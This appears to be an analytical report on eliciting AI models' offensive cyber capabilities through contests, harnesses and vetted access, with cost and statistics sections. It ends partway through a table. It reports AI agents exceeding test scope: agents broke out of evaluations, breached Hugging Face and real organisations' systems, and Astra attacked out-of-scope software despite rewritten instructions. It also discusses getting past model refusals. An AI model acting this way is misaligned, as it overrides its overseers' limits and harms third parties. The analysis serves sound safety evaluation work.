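Refusals evidently did little to hinder the best teams in AI vs. Humans, whose agents solved almost every challenge. Developers have since added much stronger safeguards to the public versions of their models. OpenAI measured their effect on Astra by testing it on security tasks with both ordinary access and Daybreak Blue, a looser configuration for vetted security workers. On tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% with ordinary access to 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved simulating an attack on an organisation's defences, it rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

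A team that entered a contest with an ordinary Astra account might therefore mostly learn what OpenAI blocks. The model might refuse fewer CTF puzzles than tasks in OpenAI's tests, though, because the puzzles may look more harmless. OpenAI also watches for repeated attempts to chain exploits and for large-scale searches for flaws, and it can restrict or ban accounts that make them. Serious elicitation involves many repeated attempts, so it could easily look like misuse. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

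AISI doesn't face these restrictions when it tests by arrangement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its public release with the cyber classifiers (filters that normally block hacking activity) switched off. AISI tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in much the same way, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model succeeded in every run on a simulated company network with no planted route of attack. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. AISI still treated the result as a minimum, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes the institute as believing that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it reported.

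A contest with the public model still shows what someone with an ordinary account and plenty of persistence can achieve, which is the immediate risk after a release. If a team gets past the refusals, the developer learns about a weakness in its safeguards. But a low score is much weaker evidence about latent capability than it was in 2025, because refusals could now explain it, as could the harness, the budget or the model itself. An organiser could reduce the ambiguity by requiring teams to record every refusal and running the same challenges with downloadable models that have weaker restrictions.

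### Before and after release

Internal results can arrive early enough to delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August to add safeguards, after concluding that the model might be Critical. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after a security incident in July, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, adds that OpenAI later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over doubts that its protections would be sufficient.

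Outside teams can only enter models that are already available to them, so contest results normally arrive after the developer has decided to release. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still tighten the filters, restrict accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions in stages, first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue. A contest between two of those stages could influence the next one. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so a contest would have to take place before release to prevent harm.

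Commissioned evaluations can take place before release even if the public hears about them later. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, says AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model came out. According to OpenAI, the institute had tested a pre-release version. We therefore can't tell from the publication date whether the developer knew the result in time or changed anything because of it.

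### Could a contest use vetted access?

Daybreak Blue could be a way around the refusals. Organisations can apply for access on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Members also have to turn on extra account security. A contest organiser could ask every AI team to join before the event, or could apply as an organisation and supply the accounts itself. Hacking a CTF challenge seems close to the programme's purpose because the organiser provides the target and authorises the work. However, OpenAI designed the programme for defensive work and would have to agree to this use.

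Such a contest would be less open. OpenAI restricts access for high-risk organisations and places, and teams would need time to pass its checks. Anonymous entrants and students who joined on the last evening could not take part, though they are among the people whose unfamiliar ideas make a crowd worth consulting. The organiser might also need OpenAI's permission to test its model, and would then lose some of the independence that distinguishes a contest from a commissioned evaluation.

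Vetted access would not remove every restriction either. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate OpenAI test of advanced cyber work, because OpenAI designed the programme to keep blocking the most dangerous help. A contest on these terms could study exploit writing but would probably underestimate how well the model can carry out harder attacks. Access also begins only after launch, so it does not solve the timing problem.

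The testing interface that OpenAI gave to four private red-teaming companies before Astra's release would be closer to what insiders use. The companies were looking for ways past the model's safeguards, and the interface showed which safeguard had blocked each attempt. A developer could offer something similar to the finalists of a contest, with the filters off and a non-disclosure period until release. Teams would qualify in an open round using public models, and only the best would work on the new one. This would preserve much of the crowd's variety and get the results to the developer in time, but the developer would have to trust the finalists with a model it considers dangerous.

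### When tests reach real targets

Events in 2026 made that trust harder to give. In July, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, after a mistake left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security lists both among a series of incidents in which AI systems went beyond the limits of a test.

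Specialist outside testers had the same problem. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports incidents at AISI and Irregular. AISI identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of a test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation began on 25 July, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, a model attacked a real website that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise.

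AISI's case shows that better containment can make elicitation worse. The institute had earlier given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a real attacker. For its December report on GPT-6.2 Astra, it ran every test offline, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Offline testing is safer, but an agent that can't look anything up or download a missing tool may fail at something it could do for an attacker. Developers and commissioned evaluators now have to decide how much realism to give up, and a low score now needs to be interpreted more cautiously if the test was offline.

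Written instructions cannot reliably replace isolation. In some runs of AISI's simulated tests, Astra attacked software outside the agreed scope. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to name exactly which parts of the environment were in scope. Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, so it is hard to say how often it would do this elsewhere. Anyone running an agent with its filters off should still assume that it may break the rules of the exercise.

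The organiser of an open contest has much less control than a laboratory does. Teams usually run their own agents on their own internet-connected machines, and the organiser sees little beyond the flags they submit. This may be acceptable with public models, because the developer's filters and monitoring still apply. With unrestricted models, containment could fail at any team, and few teams would have security staff watching for unusual activity at night.

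It would be safer for teams to submit their harnesses and for the organiser to run them in a closed environment. This would suit puzzles that need only local files, like those in AI vs. Humans. For other challenges, the organiser could put the target machines inside the same closed network. Teams could not watch a run and fix a fault halfway through, which may account for much of their advantage. The organiser would also take on the computing and security work that teams normally do.

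OpenAI said in August that it would review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it sets rules for monitoring and stopping a run. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its own security changes and said the work was not finished. Any developer that lends an unreleased model to a contest will probably expect at least as much from the organiser.

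## Why a second team often gets more from the same model

A contest that uses only public models avoids most of the security problems of lending out an unreleased one. Its value depends on whether outside teams can get more from those models than the developer's staff already have. The main evidence is follow-up studies in which a second team reports a much higher result than the one first published. Petrov and Volkov cite two of these in support of open contests: Google's work on memory-bug tests from Meta, and Palisade's own work on a set of high-school hacking puzzles. In 2025 the security company XBOW made a similar claim about OpenAI's GPT-5.

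None of these second teams was competing in an open contest, so the cases can show that a second look at a model helps, but not that a crowd would find more than one good team would.

### Meta's memory-bug tests

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), published in April 2024, tested several models, including GPT-4 and Meta's own Llama 3. Two of the tests concern errors in how a program handles memory. In the buffer-overflow test, the model must write an input that overruns the space the program has reserved for it, so that the program prints a score that normal use can't produce. In the advanced memory-corruption test, the input must crash the program. The best scores were 5% on the first test and 24% on the second, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

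The set-up gave the models little chance, because a model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning. It couldn't run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, instead gave models a harness called Naptime. It let a model look up parts of the code, do calculations in Python, watch the program run in a debugger and submit a solution for automatic checking. They allowed up to 20 separate attempts, each with up to 16 steps. The best scores rose to 100% and 76%.

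The second of these increases is smaller than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 76%, had scored 16% in Meta's tests, and the 24% was another model's score. Some test programs also had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 76% to 55%. They had also added AddressSanitizer, a tool that visibly stops a program when it misuses memory, which alone roughly doubled the model's score on a single attempt.

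Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt many times, so readers can separate the effect of the harness from that of repeated attempts. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The memory-corruption column uses the corrected programs, with AddressSanitizer in every row.

| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 2% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 20% | 32% |
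| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, most of the improvement came from the tools. A single attempt with Naptime did far better than 20 attempts without it. On memory corruption, the tools and the extra attempts each added only six points when used alone but 29 when used together, so a tester who tried them one at a time might have given up on both.

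Weaker models gained much less. Given 20 attempts on buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% with Meta's prompt and 21% with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain several tools reliably. The prompt also held these models back because it left out that they had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence to explain this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, from 26% to 72%.

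An outsider could easily have thought of that sentence. The rest of the work drew on rare experience. Project Zero's staff look for software flaws for a living and had been building Naptime since mid-2023, well before Meta published its tests. They also work for Google, which develops its own models. The case is therefore a good argument for having specialists test a model, but a developer can employ them itself.

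### Five weeks on InterCode-CTF

Palisade's example began with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from the picoCTF practice platform. In the original study, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind later tested its Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the challenges, and the model solved 24. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported an agent that solved 81 of 85, or 95%. The study left out the other 15 challenges, most of which needed web pages that no longer existed.

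The 95% agent used GPT-4o for most of its work and a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning. With GPT-4o alone, it solved 79 of the 85 challenges in five attempts, which is the 92% that Petrov and Volkov cite as the result of five weeks of elicitation. They compare this with a 40% score that they attribute to GPT-4o, but the older GPT-4 achieved that score. Turtayev and his colleagues also ran GPT-4o in a version of the original harness, where it solved only 26 challenges in one attempt and 43 in ten. The gain for GPT-4o was therefore larger than the published comparison suggests.

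Most of the changes were simple. The original harness showed the model only its last five commands, cut each output to 500 characters and stopped after ten commands. Agents sometimes found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The new harness kept the full history, showed up to 3,500 characters of each output and allowed 30 turns. Palisade installed the programs the model had tried to use, and made the model give its commands and flags in a fixed format. The model also wrote down a thought before each command (a method called ReAct) and made a plan partway through.

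No single change accounts for the result. Turtayev and colleagues removed features one at a time from the agent that solved 81 challenges. It solved eight fewer without the fixed format, four fewer when limited to ten turns, and three fewer without the plan. Having the agent explore several lines of attack side by side solved no additional challenges. The improvement came from reading logs and fixing faults over five weeks, and one of the four authors did all the experimental work. An in-house team could probably have done the same in that time without any ideas from a crowd.

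Unlike contest teams, Palisade could also see which challenges its agent failed, adjust the harness and then report the score on the same challenges. Some of the adjustments may not help much elsewhere. A few months later, Palisade entered the same design, under the name React&Plan, in the two Hack The Box contests. It solved 14 of 20 challenges in the first and 2 of 62 in the second. The lack of a network connection probably explains much of the second result. But the first contest needed no connection, and other agents still solved five more challenges than React&Plan, even though the same design had almost completed InterCode-CTF.

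The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. When Turtayev and his colleagues told the agent to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, although seven of these looked solvable in a step or two. An agent based on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags from unrelated challenges. This evidence casts some doubt on the final score, but less on the improvement, because GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 26.

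### GPT-5 in XBOW's harness

Of the three claims, only the one about GPT-5 concerns a developer's tests before a release. In the system card released with GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as its earlier model o3 on more than 100 public CTF challenges. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and estimated how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. Without hints, GPT-5 failed all five of OpenAI's cyber ranges. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its High threshold but added that better elicitation could raise the scores substantially.

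XBOW, which sells an AI agent for penetration testing (attacking a customer's systems with permission to find their weaknesses), soon gave a much more favourable account of GPT-5. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the agent's pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmarks rose from 55% to 79% when it ran on GPT-5. On real targets, it broke into nearly twice as many systems in the same time. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities the previous version had found, while the previous version found only 23% of those the GPT-5 agent had found.

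These figures measure the effect of changing the model, not the harness. XBOW kept its own harness and replaced a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models with GPT-5. OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with o3 on different tasks. Both companies could be right, because GPT-5 might match o3 on public puzzles and still beat the Sonnet and Gemini mixture at attacking websites. To show that XBOW got more out of GPT-5 than OpenAI did, somebody would have to run the model in both harnesses on the same tasks. XBOW did not publish such a test, and it has a commercial interest in crediting its platform for the gain.

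Its explanation is still plausible. De Moor and Ziegler credit tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, and a coordinator that directs the search. They think GPT-5 suited this harness because it could write long, correct sequences of commands to explore a target and act on what they found. Earlier reasoning models had done worse in the same harness than models that reasoned less. XBOW's staff once watched DeepSeek R1 reason for many minutes before contacting a website, then write an elaborate attack that got every address on the site wrong. If a harness can suit one model and not another, a developer that reuses its harness for each release may miss a new model's improvement.

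OpenAI's own results also contained a sign of poor elicitation. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of the model, did noticeably better on the cyber ranges than the full version. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full version typically ended its runs sooner. When a smaller model beats a larger one from the same family, testers can reasonably suspect that they haven't yet brought out everything the larger one can do.

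OpenAI also commissioned Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to test GPT-5 for the same system card. The firm detected, in time for the release, an improvement that OpenAI's own tests had missed. It found that GPT-5 was better than o3 and could complete several challenges that o3 had failed. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. In *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Irregular called the model smarter than its predecessors but not yet a dependable offensive tool.

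### Four harnesses and three models

To compare the effect of the harness with that of the model, a tester has to try every combination of the two on the same tasks. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. Alongside a 24-hour university contest, they used 17 previously unpublished challenges to test three Claude models with Claude Code, two research harnesses built for CTFs (the NYU agent and Cybench), and an unnamed commercial security assistant. Each combination had up to three attempts at each challenge. The table shows how many challenges each combination solved.

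| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The commercial assistant with Sonnet 4.5 would have come second among the human teams, in a run that cost about $95. With only 17 challenges, luck could easily explain the difference between 12 and 11, but it is unlikely to explain the difference between 12 and 3.

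In Tang and colleagues' results, the harness matters just as much as the model, although they call model capability the dominant bottleneck. The average success rate across the four harnesses falls from 49% with Sonnet 4.5 to 15% with Haiku 3.5, while the average across the three models falls from 49% with the commercial assistant to 12% with Cybench. Haiku solved only three challenges even in the best harness. Sonnet 4.5 also solved only three in the Cybench harness, as many as the much weaker Haiku solved in each of the other three.

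The model limits how much a better harness can help. A better harness did little for Haiku, just as Naptime had done little for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a tester assessing how dangerous a particular new model is cannot switch models, and if that model is strong, the choice of harness can change the result from 3 challenges solved to 12.

The two harnesses designed for CTFs did worst. Sonnet 4.5 failed all three cryptography challenges in the Cybench harness but solved all three in each of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute this to restrictive tools. The CTF harnesses make a model use special commands it may not know well, such as a custom function for reading a file, while the better ones let it type ordinary commands and install whatever it needs. The NYU agent failed the web challenges largely because its network tool could not keep an interactive session open. An in-house team that relied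 on a specialised harness from a year or two earlier could underestimate a much stronger model for the same reason.

A second look by the same people also helped. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the commercial assistant to return to the five challenges it had failed and guide it where necessary. They solved two more, enough for first place. In one of these, the assistant had spent its whole budget trying to run a program that opened a window, on a machine without a display. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The developers knew which challenges had gone wrong, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of reviewing failures than for that of independent testers.

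### Does the harness still matter?

Developers and outsiders now have much better general-purpose harnesses than in 2024, which may leave a second team less to improve. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), the largest cyber comparison from 2026, gives mixed evidence on this. It tested one of Alias Robotics' own models in five harnesses on 33 challenges from the Cybench collection. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each solved 15, two smaller harnesses solved 10 each, and CAI, the best AI entrant in both Hack The Box contests, solved only 7. Each CAI run was limited to $10 and 100 turns, which may have lowered its score.

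The range from 7 to 15 is wide, but the two leading harnesses tied. The experiment may also exaggerate how much the harness matters for the most capable models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a model of moderate ability because a stronger one would have solved the easier challenges in every harness, narrowing the differences.

Research on ordinary programming tasks is just as divided. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. But tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so a wasteful harness can still lower a score if the tester sets a tight token budget.

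Figures in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, suggest that the gap between harnesses is narrowing. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on a set of programming tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, high scores have less room to differ. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on a harder set of tasks. It also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on other programming tasks.

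The best harness may depend on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex, and switching harnesses helped some models and hurt others. A developer therefore can't pick a harness once and expect it to be the best for every later model.

The large differences in the cyber studies are mostly between flexible harnesses and restrictive ones. Good general-purpose harnesses perform similarly, solving 12 and 11 challenges in the university contest and 15 each on the Cybench collection. A developer that tests with its own coding agent, as OpenAI did with Codex for Astra, has probably already avoided the faults that lowered the first teams' scores most in 2024. Outsiders would have to find subtler improvements, or spend more on each task, to get better results.

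### How much the best of several teams gains

The best outside team may be better than the in-house team even if most outside teams are worse. The chance of this depends on how many teams enter, how much their scores vary and how similar the teams are to one another.

Suppose that all the entrants are equally good on average, and that each one's score varies from contest to contest with a standard deviation of s. Part of this variation affects everybody. If the shared model happens to be weak at that year's cryptography, for instance, all the scores fall together. The correlation r between two entrants' scores measures the size of the shared part. Only the remaining variation, which has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), can separate one entrant from another. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among n entrants is

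mean + s × √(1 − r) × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average value of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two entrants and 1.35 for seven. The table shows the expected lead of the best entrant over the average one, in points, when s is 10.

| Entrants | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 8.4 |

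If an in-house team scores 8 points more than the average entrant and the correlation is 0.5, the organiser needs at least five outside teams before the best of them can be expected to beat it. The best of seven can be expected to score 9.6 points above the average. With a correlation of 0.8, the organiser would need 17 teams, and at 0.9 more than a hundred. When the correlation is this high, finding entrants who work differently is much more useful than finding more of the same.

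The result of a single contest can differ a good deal from the expected values. If the in-house team's lead is exactly 8 points, the best of seven entrants beats that team in about 62% of contests when the correlation is 0.5, and in about 23% when it is 0.8. A sponsor could therefore run a sensible contest and still learn nothing new.

An organiser who estimates the spread of scores from a single contest's leaderboard should multiply it by m(n) and leave out the factor √(1 − r). That spread already excludes the shared variation, because all the entrants faced the same challenges on the same day, so including the factor would count the correlation twice.

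Real entrants also differ in skill. One strong team can contribute more than a dozen weak ones, as CAI did in Cyber Apocalypse. In the university contest, Tang and colleagues gave human players an AI assistant with access to the same models as the autonomous agents, and most teams still did worse than the best agents. After each failure, some inexperienced players handed the assistant the whole challenge again in the same conversation. This worked 13% of the time, compared with an overall success rate of 27% for novices. With many such players, the average entrant would trail an in-house team by much more than 8 points. The formula also fails when scores are capped, since the best of a thousand agents could not have scored more than 20 in AI vs. Humans.

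### What makes entrants alike

Entrants' results probably resemble one another mainly because the entrants use the same model. If the model lacks the knowledge that a challenge requires, adding harnesses won't supply it. In the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 of the 33 challenges, and 14 of these were the same. Adding CAI and one of the smaller harnesses raised the number solved by at least one harness to 17, and adding the fifth harness raised it to 18, leaving 15 that none of them solved.

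Copied harnesses also make teams' attempts less independent. In AI vs. Humans, the outside team Imperturbable used Claude Code and a modified academic harness, while Palisade's best agent was Claude Code with a CTF prompt. The two agents therefore shared some strengths and faults, so Petrov and Volkov's table of seven agents contains fewer than seven independent attempts. If an organiser publishes the winning harness, next year's entrants will be better on average but more alike. Teams that copy the winner could beat the in-house team and still all miss the same kinds of ability.

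An organiser could reduce the overlap by giving teams credits for several different models, or by paying extra for a challenge that no other team solved. Under the second rule, a team whose agent finished tenth overall could still earn the extra payment. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest combining several harnesses with several models, because they found that adding harnesses around a single model soon stopped helping.

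### The winner is partly lucky

The best score in a contest also depends more on luck than the average score does. Suppose seven teams enter identical agents, each with an even chance of solving each of 20 challenges. On average, each agent will solve 10, but the best of the seven will solve 13. If the developer had run the same agent once and solved 10, the contest would seem to have revealed a hidden ability to solve three more. The developer could have expected the same score by running its own agent seven times and counting only the best run.

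The Alias Robotics study shows such luck. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four of the harnesses a second time, side by side, the harnesses again solved 17 challenges between them. But this time they solved one that all four had failed before, and all four failed one that at least one of them had previously solved. The paper also contradicts itself about which harnesses solved challenges that no other could. One passage credits CAI with one such challenge and another credits it with four, so the paper's evidence that different harnesses have different strengths is weak.

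In a third run, the researchers let the harnesses share notes, and the total rose by two challenges to 19. They attribute the increase to cooperation, but ordinary variation between runs could produce a gain of that size. CAI solved three of the five challenges they list as new without reading or writing any notes, so chance is a better explanation for those three.

A lucky solve proves that the model can capture the flag, but it doesn't show that the winning team has a better method, or that the agent would succeed often enough to be useful. To find out, the organiser would have to run the winner's agent several more times on the same challenges and then on new ones, and give the developer's own agent the same number of attempts and the same token budget. If the winner's lead disappears, the developer can get most of the benefit by paying for more attempts. If the lead remains, the outside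 team has found a way of using the model that the developer's staff had missed.

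## What each result costs and who pays

A developer that wants to draw more capability out of a model can pay its own staff to make further attempts or offer outsiders a prize. Petrov and Volkov call elicitation bounties a "cost-effective" way to keep up with AI capabilities and point out that their AI teams performed well for only $7,500 in prizes, though the prizes were only part of what the contests cost.

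### Whose costs count

The sponsor's cost is what the organiser or funder spends on prizes, staff and other purchases. The total cost is everything all the participants use up, including unpaid hours and donated computing. Prizes don't add to the total because they move money from the sponsor to entrants, whose work is already included. The marginal cost is the cost of one more finding, given what people have already built and paid for.

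| Item | Who pays in an open contest | Who pays for in-house work |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation work | Entrants, whom prizes may partly repay | The developer, through salaries |
| Model usage | Entrants, or AI companies that donate credits | The developer, which runs its own model |
| Challenges and platform | The organiser or a partner company | The developer, unless it uses public tasks |
| Human comparison data | Human players, who give their time | The developer, if it hires people to do the tasks |
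| Checking results | The organiser, with little work if flags settle the score | The developer, through salaries |

In AI vs. Humans, Hack The Box provided the challenges, helped organise the event and supplied the data. Petrov and Volkov don't price this help or the time of Palisade's staff, so the full cost of running the contest was higher than $7,500.

Contests have their clearest cost advantage in collecting human comparison data. In Cyber Apocalypse, 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge. Paying one member of each team $100 for one hour would have cost about $400,000. The players were competing anyway, so their solving times cost Palisade very little. Tang and colleagues paid 41 study participants $10 each, or $410 in all, for their university contest.

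### Palisade's $7,500

Three outside agents, CAI, FCT and Imperturbable, each solved 19 of the 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans. Dividing the prize pool by three gives a notional price of $2,500 per result. However, CTFtime advertised that participants would compete against the AI teams "and each other" for the pool, so human teams may have won some of it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI, the best AI entrant, received $750.

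CAI's builders told Palisade that they spent about 500 hours developing their harness, and Imperturbable's builder reported 17. At an assumed $100 an hour, those 517 hours would cost $51,700, about seven times the prize pool. The estimate leaves out FCT, the other outside teams, the organisers and everyone's model usage.

But Alias Robotics spent the 500 hours on a general security tool that it could use again, not just on winning $750. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's entries in five contests that year. Spread evenly over those contests, the original 500 hours come to $10,000 each, although later upgrades would add to that. The extra cost of entering AI vs. Humans was much smaller, probably some preparation, three hours of running time and the model usage.

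Imperturbable better shows the cost of preparing for a contest with existing tools. Its builder mostly adjusted prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing flags and make it inspect a challenge before choosing a strategy. That work would cost $1,700 at the same hourly rate, and the agent solved as many challenges as CAI.

The cost per result also depends on what counts as new information. In AI vs. Humans, the outside agents solved no challenges that Palisade's own agents hadn't, so by that measure the prize money produced nothing new. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges, including at least 10 that Palisade's three agents had missed. Petrov and Volkov put the total prize money for both events at $7,500. The pool for the first event was also $7,500, so the AI track in Cyber Apocalypse apparently had no prize money of its own.

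### The price of one more team

A sponsor with a fixed prize pool pays nothing extra when another team enters, but that team still has to do the work. We can estimate the marginal cost with the earlier formula for the best of several entrants. If each entrant's work costs c, adding one more to n existing entrants raises the expected best score at a cost per point of

c / (s × √(1 − r) × (m(n + 1) − m(n)))

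The other symbols mean the same as in that formula. The table uses Imperturbable's $1,700 for c, 10 points for s and 0.5 for r.

| Entrant added | Gain in expected best score | Labour cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 2.0 points | $850 |
| 8th | 0.5 points | $3,400 |
| 21st | 0.15 points | $11,000 |

The sponsor has a reason to keep inviting teams, because even a tiny improvement costs it nothing. The teams would prefer fewer competitors, since each new entrant lowers everyone else's chance of a prize.

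### What the models cost to run

Model usage can be a small part of the total cost. In Tang and colleagues' study, the best autonomous run solved 12 of 17 challenges for $95.32 (their introduction gives $96.32), including the money spent on failures. The three cryptography challenges cost about 20 cents each, and the agent solved them all. Five challenges in a mixed category cost about $11 each, and it solved only two.

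The study gives average costs for each type of challenge, which we can use to calculate the total for other combinations of harness and model.

| Harness and model | Challenges solved | Total model usage | Usage per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | $57 | $5 |
| Commercial assistant, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | $95 | $8 |
| NYU agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | $97 | $14 |
| Commercial assistant, Opus 4.1 | 10 | $420 | $42 |
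| Commercial assistant, Haiku 3.5 | 3 | $128 | $43 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the commercial assistant solved one more challenge than Claude Code but cost $38 more. That difference is over seven times Claude Code's average cost per solve. Haiku has the lowest price per token of the three models, but it was the most expensive per solved challenge because most of the money went to failed attempts. These totals exclude the labour of building the harnesses and writing the challenges.

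Harder tests need much more computing. *Cybersecurity AI* puts the cost of running its harness with Claude Opus 4.5 at $5.94 per million tokens, although its stated prices and token mix imply about $5.20. At these rates, one run of 50 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its harder CTF tasks, would cost $260 to $300. Ten runs of 100 million tokens on a single cyber range would cost $5,200 to $5,900, which is most of Palisade's prize pool. A developer's cost may be quite different, because it pays for its own computing rather than paying the public price.

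Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim that using their own model, with occasional help from Opus, reduces the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119. They count their model as almost free because Alias Robotics sells it as a subscription with unlimited tokens. The claimed saving therefore leaves out the subscription fee and the company's cost of running the model.

Entrants who pay for their own tokens may stop before they reach the limit of what a model can do. *Neurogrid CTF* describes 0ca's entry in an AI-only contest that Hack The Box held in November 2025. 0ca began with a free model on six machines, switched to stronger paid models, and abandoned one method because it had become expensive. 0ca tried Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more challenges. The agent finished fifth, and 0ca thinks that using the best models more aggressively from the start would have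 been better.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI won a top prize of $50,000 at Neurogrid, but 0ca describes the prize as $50,000 "in AI credits for the top 3 teams". If 0ca is right, the prize was not cash and CAI probably received only part of it. Credits are worth less than their face value to a team that doesn't need them, and they may cost the sponsor little if an AI company donates them.

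### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much more expensive contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Teams built defensive systems that found and patched flaws in open-source software without human help. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program, but didn't have to break into anything. We therefore can't use the contest's costs to estimate the price of eliciting a full attack, but they do show how much the cost per result can depend on how we count.

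DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the total prize money at $29.5 million, including $7 million for small businesses in the initial phase. Seven semifinalists received $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The top three teams in the final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, later added $1.4 million to help the teams put their systems into real use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits.

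In the final, the systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. DARPA announced that they had also found 18 real flaws and provided 11 patches for them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later put the number of real flaws at 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct judgement of a bug report, or a bundle of related findings. He puts total spending in the final at $359,000, with $82,000 spent on language models and the rest on other computing. If the $152 average is based on that total, there were about 2,360 successful tasks, far more than the number of distinct flaws. Repeated submissions probably explain much of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues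 report that one team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

We can calculate three very different prices from their count of real flaws. The last row also includes the 22 planted flaws and one real flaw that teams found in the semifinal.

| Cost | Result | Number of results | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and model usage in the final, $359,000 | Successful task | About 2,360 | $152 |
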